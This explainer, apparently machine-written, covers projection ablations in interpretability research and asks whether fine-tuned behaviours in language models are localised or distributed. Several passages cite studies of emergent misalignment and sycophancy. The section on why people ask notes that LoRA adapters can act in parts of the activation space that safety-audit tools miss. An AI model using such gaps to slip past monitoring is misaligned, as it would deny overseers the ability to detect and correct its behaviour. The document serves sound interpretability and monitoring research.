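# Can projection ablations show whether a fine-tuned behaviour is localised or distributed?

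## What a projection ablation does, and what “localised” and “distributed” mean

In a projection ablation, researchers delete chosen directions from a neural network's internal vectors, or from its weights, and measure how its behaviour changes. They often use this on language models to study the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, so that it answers medical questions better, say, or refuses dangerous requests. They ask whether the new behaviour is localised, meaning that a few directions inside the model carry it, or distributed, meaning that a large part of the network does. Each word covers several different claims, and a single ablation usually gives evidence about only one of them.

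### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. Each part reads the current vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. The running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has some hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever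 a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a layer near the end can use what a layer near the start added.

An activation is the value such a vector takes on a particular input, so activations differ from one input to the next. The weights, which are the entries of the layers' matrices, stay fixed after training.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning does this to raise the probability of given responses to given prompts. If a matrix was W₀ before and W afterwards, then ΔW = W − W₀ is the weight change, and full fine-tuning can alter every entry of it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs fewer computing resources and is now very widely used. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns ΔW as a product BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. Here r is the rank of the change, the number of independent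 directions in which it can move the matrix's output. For any input x, A reduces x to r numbers, which set how much of each column of B is added to the output. The change in output is therefore always a mixture of the same r columns. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can suffice where the full rank is 12,288. LoRA imposes this low rank, so finding a low-rank ΔW in a LoRA model is not a discovery.

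### Removing a subspace, and keeping only a subspace

Suppose a researcher has used some method to choose k directions in the residual stream, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Their linear combinations form a subspace of rank k. If the directions are the columns of a matrix U, then the matrix P = UUᵀ is the projector onto this subspace. For any activation h, Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The rest, (I − P)h, lies in the complement, which contains every direction at right angles to the subspace. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

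Suppose h = (2, 1, 3) and we project onto a single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The amount of u in h is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2, so Ph = 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (I − P)h = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The two parts add up to h, and their squared lengths, 4 and 10, add up to 14, the squared length of h.

The removal test replaces h by (I − P)h while the model runs, so the later layers here receive (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no component along u. With one direction v, the operation is h − (h·v)v. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using a direction that separates two ways the model responds to the same kind of request. Because later layers write the direction back in, Jalal-Kamali removed it at all 80 layers. The behaviour fell from 21 to 9 of 50 items in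 one set and from 23 to 5 in another, whereas removing a random direction of equal norm changed nothing.

Directions from a trained classifier rarely have length one or stand at right angles to each other, so UUᵀ usually gives the wrong projection. With v = 2u in the example above, vvᵀh is four times the true projection, and subtracting it from h would reverse the component along u and triple its size. The correct projector for directions stored as the rows of a matrix M is P = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹M. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) uses this formula to remove four directions at once from a robot-control model, and compares the result with removing four random ones.

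The keep-only test, also called complement ablation, replaces h by Ph, which deletes everything outside the subspace. In the example, the later layers receive (1.2, 1.6, 0). With a rank-4 subspace in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the removal test deletes 4 dimensions and the keep-only test deletes 4,092. Some of what the keep-only test deletes may be nearly the same on every input. If the third entry of h is always about 3, the later layers have never received a 0 there, and the model may break for that reason alone.

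A centred version avoids this problem. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) replaces h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation over neutral texts. This keeps the part of h inside the subspace and sets the part outside it to its average. If μ = (1, 0, 3), then h − μ = (1, 1, 0), the amount of u in it is 1.4, and the result is (1, 0, 3) + (0.84, 1.12, 0) = (1.84, 1.12, 3). The third entry keeps its average value.

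### Three questions inside one word

A behaviour is localised if a named small subspace or set of components carries it, so that removing this part removes the behaviour and keeping only this part preserves it. It is distributed if no small subspace or set of components of the kind tested does this. The kind tested matters because researchers trace behaviour to many different units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these units, which include whole layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that match no single neuron. A researcher can test every layer or head, but there are infinitely many directions, so failing to find a good one is weaker evidence that none exists.

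“Localised” can mean that the behaviour uses few directions. These can be counted by running the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same inputs, subtracting the activations, and stacking the differences as the rows of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the number of directions that the change uses, and the singular value decomposition gives the share of the variation along each. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, after full fine-tuning on each of four tasks. Depending on the task, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the variation in the change at layer 7, but only 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. So the same fine-tune can look almost one-dimensional early in the network and fairly spread out near its end. However, Chopra subtracts the average change before the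 decomposition, which removes any shift that is the same on every input, even though such a shift is a one-direction change. The figures also describe only variation in the activations, and measuring how much of the behaviour depends on a direction requires an intervention.

"Localised" can also mean that the behaviour depends on few layers or components. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores documents for relevance to a search query. It was fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA updates to the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers. The researchers kept the attention updates in one window of six layers at a time and reset the attention weights in all other layers to their starting values. The starting model scored 0.199 for ranking quality and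 the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.911. Windows within layers 10 to 18 raised the score by more than 0.4, over half the full gain. Leaving out layers 13 to 18 also lowered it more than leaving out any other window. This is decent evidence that the attention updates matter most in the middle layers. It doesn't show where the MLP updates matter, because they stayed on in every layer, and the gain of 0.4 includes whatever they contributed.

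The remaining ambiguity is whether "localised" describes the weights or the activations. A rank-r ΔW changes its own matrix's output in only r directions, but a fine-tuned model usually has many such matrices, each with its own directions, and non-linear layers between them. The change in the residual stream can therefore cover far more than r directions, as *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) points out. In its experiments on Gemma-2-9B, the average size of the activation change grew about eighteenfold between layer 5 and layer 38, even for rank-4 adapters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between weight and activation changes more exactly. A weight change is the same for every input, while the activation change it produces varies with the input. For small changes, shifting the activations that enter an MLP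 reproduces most of the effect of changing its weights, but misses one term that comes from the change to the output matrix. The errors grow with the square of the change, so even this partial match fails for larger changes.

A researcher can project weights instead of activations. The operation W → (I − P)W deletes whatever the matrix would write into the subspace, and W → W(I − P) deletes whatever it would read from there. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses deletions of this sort, which affect every later input, whereas an activation projection works only while it is being applied to the running model. The two methods can give different results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that projecting one subspace out of the activations during training cut broadly harmful answers from 27.7 to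 0.0 per cent, while applying the same projection to the weight gradient had no effect.

A behaviour can be localised in terms of directions but distributed in terms of layers, or the reverse. Suppose fine-tuning makes each of 32 layers add the same small amount of a direction u to the residual stream. Projecting out u after the last layer removes the whole effect, so the behaviour is localised to one direction. Restoring the old weights of any one layer removes only about a thirty-second of the effect, so the behaviour is distributed evenly across all 32 layers. Conversely, full fine-tuning of a single layer changes weights in only one place, but the resulting behaviour may use thousands of directions.

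### Neurons, directions and the choice of axes

The count also depends on the axes used. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the activation of each of 100 neurons and leaves the others unchanged. Counted in neurons, the change is spread over 100 of them, and deleting it from any one neuron removes only 1 per cent of the change's squared length. But the change is also a single vector, so projecting out that vector's direction removes all of it.

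If the amount varies with the input, for example 0.1 per neuron on one input, 0.3 on another and −0.05 on a third, every row of the stacked matrix D is a multiple of the same vector, so D has rank 1. If the 100 neurons instead changed by unrelated amounts on each input, D would have rank 100, given enough inputs. The number of changed neurons is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

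Rotating the axes means multiplying D by a rotation matrix R. This preserves the rank and the share of variation along each main direction, because R turns the rows without changing their lengths or the angles between them. But it can alter the number of neurons involved. If R makes the first new axis point along the change, a change that covered 100 neurons now involves only one.

Non-zero variance in every coordinate of the residual stream does not show that an activation change spans many dimensions, since changes along a single direction with a non-zero entry in every coordinate could produce the same result. Prasanth K observes such variance in the activation change from LoRA and takes it as a sign that the change is not confined to a low-dimensional subspace. That conclusion may still be right, but showing this would require measuring the rank of the stacked changes.

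Whether a count of neurons is meaningful depends on where in the network one counts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes the individual axes special, from a non-privileged one. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the network applies a non-linear function to each of them separately. In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that one could rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

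The theory does not hold exactly in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates do have some special significance, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured the size of the effect by matching each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another, then rotating the axes at random and matching again. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, though it fell in all 12 pairs of models, and the best rotation they could find did better than the original axes. A count of residual-stream coordinates is therefore somewhat informative, but much less so than the rank.

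### Why people ask

A localised behaviour might be monitored or changed in one place. If a single direction u carries it, a monitor needs only h·u at one layer. Prasanth K warns that safety audits may be incomplete if they use tools built on the starting model and the adapter works in a part of the residual stream that those tools do not cover. To support this, Prasanth K tried to reconstruct the adapter's changes using a dictionary of directions learned from the starting model's activations. At every layer tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the changes themselves, so a guess of zero would have done better. But some of that failure was to be expected, because the dictionary was trained on whole activations and not on differences.

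Editing a model in one place sometimes works well. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for small sets of attention heads whose removal improves a model. Switching off at most three heads in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent without further training. But they chose those heads by measuring the effect of removing them, which is the same edit they then made. Finding where a model stores something is a different task, and the result need not show where to edit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study of fact editing by Hase and colleagues, in which the layers that a causal localisation method picked out were not the best ones to change.

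## Turning the two accounts into predictions that differ

The localised account predicts that the behaviour disappears under the removal test and survives the keep-only test. The distributed account predicts the reverse for any small subspace, because most of what produces the behaviour lies outside that subspace.

A researcher needs both tests to tell the accounts apart. A behaviour that disappears under removal may depend on many other parts as well, and the complement may also carry a behaviour that survives the keep-only test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point about a related method, in which researchers overwrite some of a model's activations with those from a different input. A part can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, and vice versa.

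Crossing the two tests gives four outcomes, and each has more than one possible explanation.

| | Keep-only: behaviour survives | Keep-only: behaviour disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: behaviour disappears | Localised pattern. The subspace carries the behaviour, or carries one late step of it, such as the choice of answer symbol. | Conjunction. The behaviour needs both parts, or the subspace holds only a piece of the carrier, or the ablations damage the model in general. |
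| Removal: behaviour survives | Redundancy. Either part is enough, or a backup takes over after the removal. | Distributed pattern. No small subspace carries the behaviour, or a small one does and the researcher chose the wrong one. |

### Explanations for each outcome

The localised pattern appears in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, where two language models judged whether short arguments were valid. In a middle layer of each model, deleting a subspace of rank 2 or rank 1 lowered average accuracy from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.5, the chance level. Keeping only that subspace left accuracy at 0.96–0.99.

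Near the output, a subspace can pass the keep-only test because it carries the choice of answer symbol rather than the reasoning. This seems to have happened in the last layer tested in Qwen3-8B. The models answered with 1 or 2, and deleting the logic subspace in that layer cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero when the possible answers were 1 and 2, but did not reduce it when they were A and B. A fine-tuned behaviour with a fixed form, such as a stock refusal phrase, could mislead a researcher in the same way.

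*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates redundancy with an example from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. If only one child is stopped, the bottle still breaks, so a test that stops them one at a time finds no cause.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report something close to this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used system prompts to induce three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it, and for each kind they found the eight main directions in which activations differed from those under a neutral prompt. Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the behavioural shift for flattery, 86 per cent for agreement out of warmth and 40 per cent for agreement to avoid conflict. Removing them from sycophantic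 runs had less than 7 per cent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes sycophancy redundantly. They may well be right, but the design leaves room for doubt. Zeroing a whole layer badly disrupts a model's output, so a subspace could carry much of the sycophancy and still score low when compared with that effect. They also removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still use the persona instructions at earlier positions. Adding directions to a neutral run is a weaker test than keep-only because the rest of the neutral run stays in place.

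Backups produce a milder version of the same outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that start doing a task only when the heads that normally do it fail. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, a part that contributes 5 would appear to contribute only 1.5 when removed.

A conjunction needs both of its parts. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Disrupting either word breaks the completion, and if both are disrupted, restoring only one does not repair it.

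Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both kinds of structure in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They sorted the connections between components into OR gates (any one input is enough), AND gates (every input is needed) and ADDER gates (the inputs sum). They used single removals to do the sorting, so removing one OR connection was bound to have little effect. The double removals are more informative. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, and the AND gates typically joined components with different functions. This suggests that, at least in this model, redundant components duplicate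 each other's function, while components that are needed together do different parts of the task.

Ablating a badly chosen subspace can produce the distributed pattern even when a good subspace exists. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a researcher trains a linear classifier (a probe) that happens to read the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The behaviour survives if the later layers read the second copy, but collapses if they read the first, even though a new probe could still find y in the second.

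Jiang then showed how much this can matter in small models that had learned tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd. On two of the tasks, removing the probe's single direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Jiang then removed directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, until no probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. This reduced accuracy above chance by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. The single-direction result had therefore wrongly suggested that the models did not need the information. But in those nine cases the erasure removed an average of 66 to 100 directions, which is most of the layer, so the larger effect does not show that the behaviour is localised.

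When the results indicate redundancy or conjunction, the natural next step is to enlarge the subspace. For redundancy, the researcher searches the complement for a second carrier of the behaviour and deletes both. For conjunction, the researcher adds directions from the complement until the keep-only test preserves the behaviour. The localised account holds for the enlarged subspace if it is still small, but the distributed account gains support if the subspace has to grow until it fills most of the space. In either case, the researcher needs to test the enlarged subspace on inputs that were not used to choose it.

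### How a threshold decides the outcome

Mueller suspects that true redundancy is uncommon in language models, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually adds a measurable contribution. Additive contributions can still produce every outcome in the table if the readout is yes or no. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever a + b reaches a threshold T, where a is the contribution of the subspace and b that of the complement. Removing the subspace leaves b, and keeping only the subspace leaves a.

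| a | b | Threshold | Removal leaves | Keep-only leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3, enough | 3, enough | Redundancy |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3, too little | 3, too little | Conjunction |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6, enough | 6, enough | Redundancy |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1, too little | 5, enough | Localised pattern |
| 3.1 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.9, too little | 3.1, enough | Localised pattern |

With a = b = 3, raising the threshold from 2 to 5 changes the verdict from “either part is enough” to “both parts are needed”. Doubling the fine-tuning effect, so that a = b = 6, changes it back. The two parts contribute equally in all three cases. The last row is worse, because a nearly even split gives the same result as a split of five to one.

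More generally, suppose a is larger than b. Thresholds up to b give redundancy, thresholds above b and up to a give the localised pattern, and thresholds above a and up to a + b give conjunction. If the threshold is above a + b, the behaviour doesn't appear even without ablation. If b is larger than a, the middle range gives the distributed pattern instead. A pair of yes-or-no tests therefore shows only where the threshold lies relative to a and b.

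### Continuous measures and sweeps

A rate, such as the share of answers that show the behaviour, averages many yes-or-no outcomes and has the same problem to a lesser degree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines such a rate as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a cutoff, and points out that a smooth change in the score can appear as an abrupt change in the rate.

Suppose answers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and removing a subspace halves their average from 6 to 3. With a cutoff of 5, the rate falls from 84 to 2 per cent, and the subspace seems to carry nearly all of the behaviour. With a cutoff of 2, the rate falls from almost 100 to 84 per cent, and the subspace seems to matter little. The same caution applies to Jalal-Kamali's conclusion from the Llama experiment that the direction carries most but not all of the behaviour.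 That is fair as a statement about the rate, but the direction's share of the underlying score could be higher or lower.

Misalignment rates can also depend heavily on how a judge assigns scores. Nadaf used a language model to rate answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate largely depended on how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a continuous measure, the log-probability the model assigns to a misaligned answer minus the log-probability it assigns to an aligned answer of similar length.

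Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar quantity, the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. Raw scores suit this better than probabilities because adding 2 to a raw score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

A difference can change when either half changes, so an ablation that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference by making the wrong answer less likely. Nadaf ran into a related problem when comparing a model trained on four kinds of bad data together with one built by adding four separately trained weight changes. The jointly trained model scored 12.6 higher on the misaligned half of the measure but 9.2 lower on the full difference, because its lead on the aligned half was even larger. Reporting both halves makes such cases visible.

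A continuous measure can still change abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, attributes some sudden jumps in ability to the choice of metric, but reports that others also appear in continuous metrics during training. If a continuous score drops sharply under ablation, the threshold may be inside the model, in which case changing the readout will not remove the interaction between the parts. Researchers can also reintroduce a threshold at the end of the analysis. Mueller observes that they often measure effects continuously and then set a cutoff above which a part counts as a cause.

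A researcher can also vary the strength of the ablation, replacing h with h − λPh and increasing λ from 0 to 1. If the effects of the two parts add, which non-linear layers do not guarantee, the score falls in a straight line whose slope gives a. A score that stays flat and then drops suggests a threshold or a backup mechanism.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how a sweep can rule out a hypothesis. It studies a stage of training at which a language model picks the correct name in a sentence less often than chance. The researchers suspected that a direction encoding whether a name has appeared before caused the errors. If so, removing more of it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.297, 0.290, 0.270 and 0.230 as they subtracted 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the component along that direction, while subtracting control directions had little effect. A decline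 at all four strengths is stronger evidence than a decline at one. However, the two largest subtractions reverse the component's sign instead of just removing it, which may create activations that the model never produces on its own.

Varying the strength of the fine-tuning effect can distinguish models that give the same result in a single yes-or-no test. Scaling the effect by s multiplies both a and b by s. With a = 5, b = 1 and threshold 2, the localised pattern appears at s = 0.4, where 5s reaches 2, and lasts until s = 2, where the complement alone reaches 2. This range spans a factor of five, which is a/b. With a = 3.1, b = 2.9 and threshold 3, the pattern also appears at s = 1, but it lasts only from about s = 0.97 to 1.03.

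In a real model, the simplest way to run this sweep is to use the weights W₀ + αΔW. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) does this to trace how performance changes between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. Values of α above 1 are riskier. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) calls a weight change fragile if it loses more than half of its accuracy gain at α = 1.5. Classifying changes with a relative size of 0.01 or more as fragile matched the outcome in 7 of 8 cases, but this rule was chosen after seeing the results. Scaling the weights may not scale a and b equally, so it is worth measuring both again at each α.

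### Why the two claims need different evidence

Either of two tests can refute the claim that a behaviour is localised in a specific subspace. If the behaviour survives when the subspace is removed and the removal worked as intended, the subspace is not necessary. If the behaviour disappears under a keep-only test that leaves the model otherwise intact, the subspace is not sufficient.

A distributed claim covers every small subspace, so a single one that passes both tests refutes it. One that fails hardly supports the claim, because infinitely many others remain. A vaguer form of the localised claim says only that some small subspace carries the behaviour. Finding that subspace confirms it, but failing to find one does not refute it.

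*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows how easily an incomplete removal can be read as evidence of a distributed encoding. Adding one axis to a model's activations switched the language of its output, but removing the axis did not fully suppress the language, particularly for Spanish. The researchers infer that the encoding is partly redundant and probably spread over several dimensions. Partial redundancy fits the evidence. Spread over several dimensions is a reasonable guess, but the result is equally compatible with a rank-2 subspace whose removal would suppress the language completely.

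Ablating a thousand random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream would almost certainly miss a single direction that carries the whole behaviour, so random trials cannot replace a search. Each subspace captures on average 4/5,120, or 0.08 per cent, of the squared length of any particular direction. Random subspaces are useful as matched controls, which show the effect of an arbitrary deletion of the same size.

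A claim that a fine-tuned behaviour is distributed needs to state at least which family of subspaces the researcher searched, up to what rank, and how large an effect the search could have missed.

The family is defined by how the researcher generated candidates and at which layers. It might consist of the main directions of the activation change, directions that linear probes find, or subspaces optimised directly for an effect on the behaviour. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a narrow family to test whether one direction in the token embeddings encodes the sound pattern that decides between “a” and “an”. The researchers removed the first classifier's direction and trained a second classifier on what was left. It failed, so they concluded that the encoding is one-dimensional. This holds for linear classifiers on embeddings,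 but a non-linear trace could remain. The aim of the search also affects which subspaces it finds. *Logical subspace in LLMs* optimised its subspaces to pass the keep-only test, and such a search can miss a subspace whose removal would destroy the behaviour.

Without a limit on rank, the claim that a behaviour is distributed is trivially false, since the whole residual stream is a subspace and deleting it removes every behaviour. The search must also have reached that limit. Jiang stopped after removing 256 directions from language models with 768 dimensions, when the probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Jiang therefore treats the measured damage as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. If the damage had been small, this incomplete search could not have supported a claim that the models did not need the information.

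The bound on the missed effect is the largest change compatible with a result of "no change". Suppose a behaviour appears in 42 per cent of answers and a researcher compares 50 answers with the ablation and 50 without it. If the two samples are independent, the 95 per cent interval around the difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so even a measured difference of zero is compatible with losing almost half of the behaviour. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 750 answers per condition, or fewer if the comparison pairs answers to the same questions.

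*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports an experiment precise enough for this. The researchers selected neurons that were enough for a classifier to recognise machine-written text, then replaced their values with averages. For text from five of six generators, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons. For the sixth it fell by 1.06 points. They describe the selected neurons as one sufficient subspace among others, which is the redundancy outcome, and the small margins show that any necessary role these neurons play for the first five generators must be small. Nadaf's result is weaker because the experiment was too small to rule out effects of the size set in advance as important. When removing one component did not selectively reduce misalignment, Nadaf therefore described this as a failure to detect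 an effect.

The interval covers only the subspaces the researcher tried, so the search also needs a check. Nadaf ran such a check on a different measurement, a procedure that estimates how flat a model's loss is along a given direction. On a planted case with a known exponent of 4, the procedure returned 4.00. The equivalent for a subspace search is to build a model in which one known direction carries the behaviour and run the search on it. If the search misses that direction, its failure on another model is no evidence that the behaviour there is distributed.

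## Choosing the subspace to remove or keep

Both tests need a matrix U whose columns span the subspace. Researchers commonly obtain it from mean activations, a classifier, the main directions of the activation change, the weight change, or a search for the directions that affect the behaviour most. These methods can give quite different subspaces for the same fine-tuned model.

### Five ways to obtain a subspace

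The simplest method takes a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on inputs that elicit the behaviour and on matched inputs that don't, computes d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻), and divides d by its length to get a direction. To study fine-tuning, the researcher can instead subtract the starting model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same inputs. The method has no settings to tune, and averaging cancels much of the noise, but it picks up everything that differs between the two groups. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) used it to separate pleased messages from annoyed ones. In one model, the most reproducible direction for Yoruba messages measured length instead of mood, since it had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separates long sentences from short ones. (The cosine of two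 directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

A linear probe predicts the label from w·h + b, and the direction to remove or keep is w divided by its length. Training adjusts w for correlations between the entries of h, so a probe can separate groups that would otherwise overlap because of noise. The same adjustment can turn w away from the direction that carries the signal. Suppose h = (y + n, n), where y is the label and n is unrelated noise. The best probe is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. The group means differ only in the first entry, so d points along (1, 0). Removing d leaves (0, n), which contains no information about the label. Removing the probe's direction leaves (y/2 + n, y/2 + n), which still depends on y. This is one reason to refit a probe after an ablation, as the next section explains.

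Principal components can describe a change that runs along several directions. The researcher takes the stacked matrix of activation changes, D, from the first section, subtracts the average row, and computes the singular value decomposition D = LSVᵀ. The first k columns of V form U, and component i explains a fraction sᵢ²/Σsⱼ² of the variance, where sᵢ is the i-th singular value on the diagonal of S. The method needs no labels and orders the directions by the variance they explain.

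Centring the activation changes, by subtracting their average, removes any shift that is the same on every input, and that shift can be the main effect. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activations on three inputs by (5, 0.1), (5, −0.1) and (5, 0). After centring, only the second entry varies, so the first component is (0, 1) and accounts for all the variance, even though fine-tuning moved every activation by 5 along (1, 0). Without centring, the first component is (1, 0) and accounts for 99.97 per cent of the total squared length. A researcher who wants to centre can add the average change to the subspace as an extra direction.

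The weight change has its own main directions, given by its singular value decomposition ΔW = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. For an input x, fine-tuning therefore adds sᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the matrix's output for each i. The vᵢ are the input directions, which the change reads from, and the uᵢ are the output directions, which it writes to. The vᵢ lie in the residual stream only if the matrix reads from it, and the uᵢ only if the matrix writes to it.

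This method needs no example inputs, so it can find a behaviour even when its trigger is unknown. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses it for monitoring. It takes the top k singular vectors from the weight changes (2kL in total for a model with L layers) and measures how closely activations on new inputs align with them. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compares fine-tunes of one model by the overlap of their input-side subspaces, (1/k)‖V₁ᵀV₂‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

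A direction v with a large singular value s can have little effect if the input x has only a small component along it. With s = 10 and v·x = 0.01 the contribution is 0.1, while with s = 1 and v·x = 5 it is 5. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a medical model, therefore treats the size and spectrum of ΔW as descriptive and tests behaviour separately.

Finally, a researcher can choose U by directly optimising the quantity that the test measures. If B(h) is a score for the behaviour, gradient methods can search for the U that maximises the average of B(h) − B((I − UUᵀ)h), or for the U that changes B least when only the subspace is kept. This can find directions along which activations hardly vary, but optimised directions tend to overstate effects, for reasons given in the section on whether parts add up.

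### Why variance explained is not effect on behaviour

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a direction's effect also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines importance as variance × sensitivity. A direction with variance 90 and sensitivity 0.01 scores 0.9, while one with variance 1 and sensitivity 5 scores 5.

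Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, tested this in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. After the last layer, two directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, yet deleting the variation along them left the predictions on a sample passage essentially unchanged. Quemy then added perturbations of equal length along different directions and measured the change in next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions of greatest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. The 6.0 was bound to be high, since Quemy chose those directions using an estimate of the same quantity. That does not explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.56, which shows that perturbing the high-variance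 directions affected the predictions less than perturbing random ones.

*Variance Is Not Importance* finds a similar mismatch in a Mistral model, where the 128 directions of greatest variance overlapped by only 4 per cent with the 128 directions most correlated with a much later layer's output. Its explanation is less convincing, because it reports that sensitivity is about equal across dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. If sensitivity were equal, importance would be as concentrated as variance.

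Transformers tend to develop massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and these often produce most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small research model, one component held 93 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, compared with about 4 to 5 per cent in untrained copies. It still held 64 per cent after the last layer. Once the model had normalised each vector, which it does before computing its output, the largest component held only 6 per cent. Most of the variance therefore never reached the step that chooses the next token.

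These results concern whole activations, but the same caution applies to activation changes. The table gives Chopra's figures for the share of the centred change held by the first component in four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B. They come from up to 100 held-out texts and 2,000 token positions per task.

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79% | 33% |
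| Calling software tools | 75% | 18% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 68% | 17% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 89% | 20% |

Even the lowest share is too large to be sampling noise. If the changes were random and spread evenly over the model's 1,152 dimensions, the first component of 2,000 samples would hold about 0.3 per cent. The drop between the layers is also large and appears in every task. But Chopra did not run a behavioural ablation, so it is unknown whether removing the first component at layer 7 would remove the trained skill.

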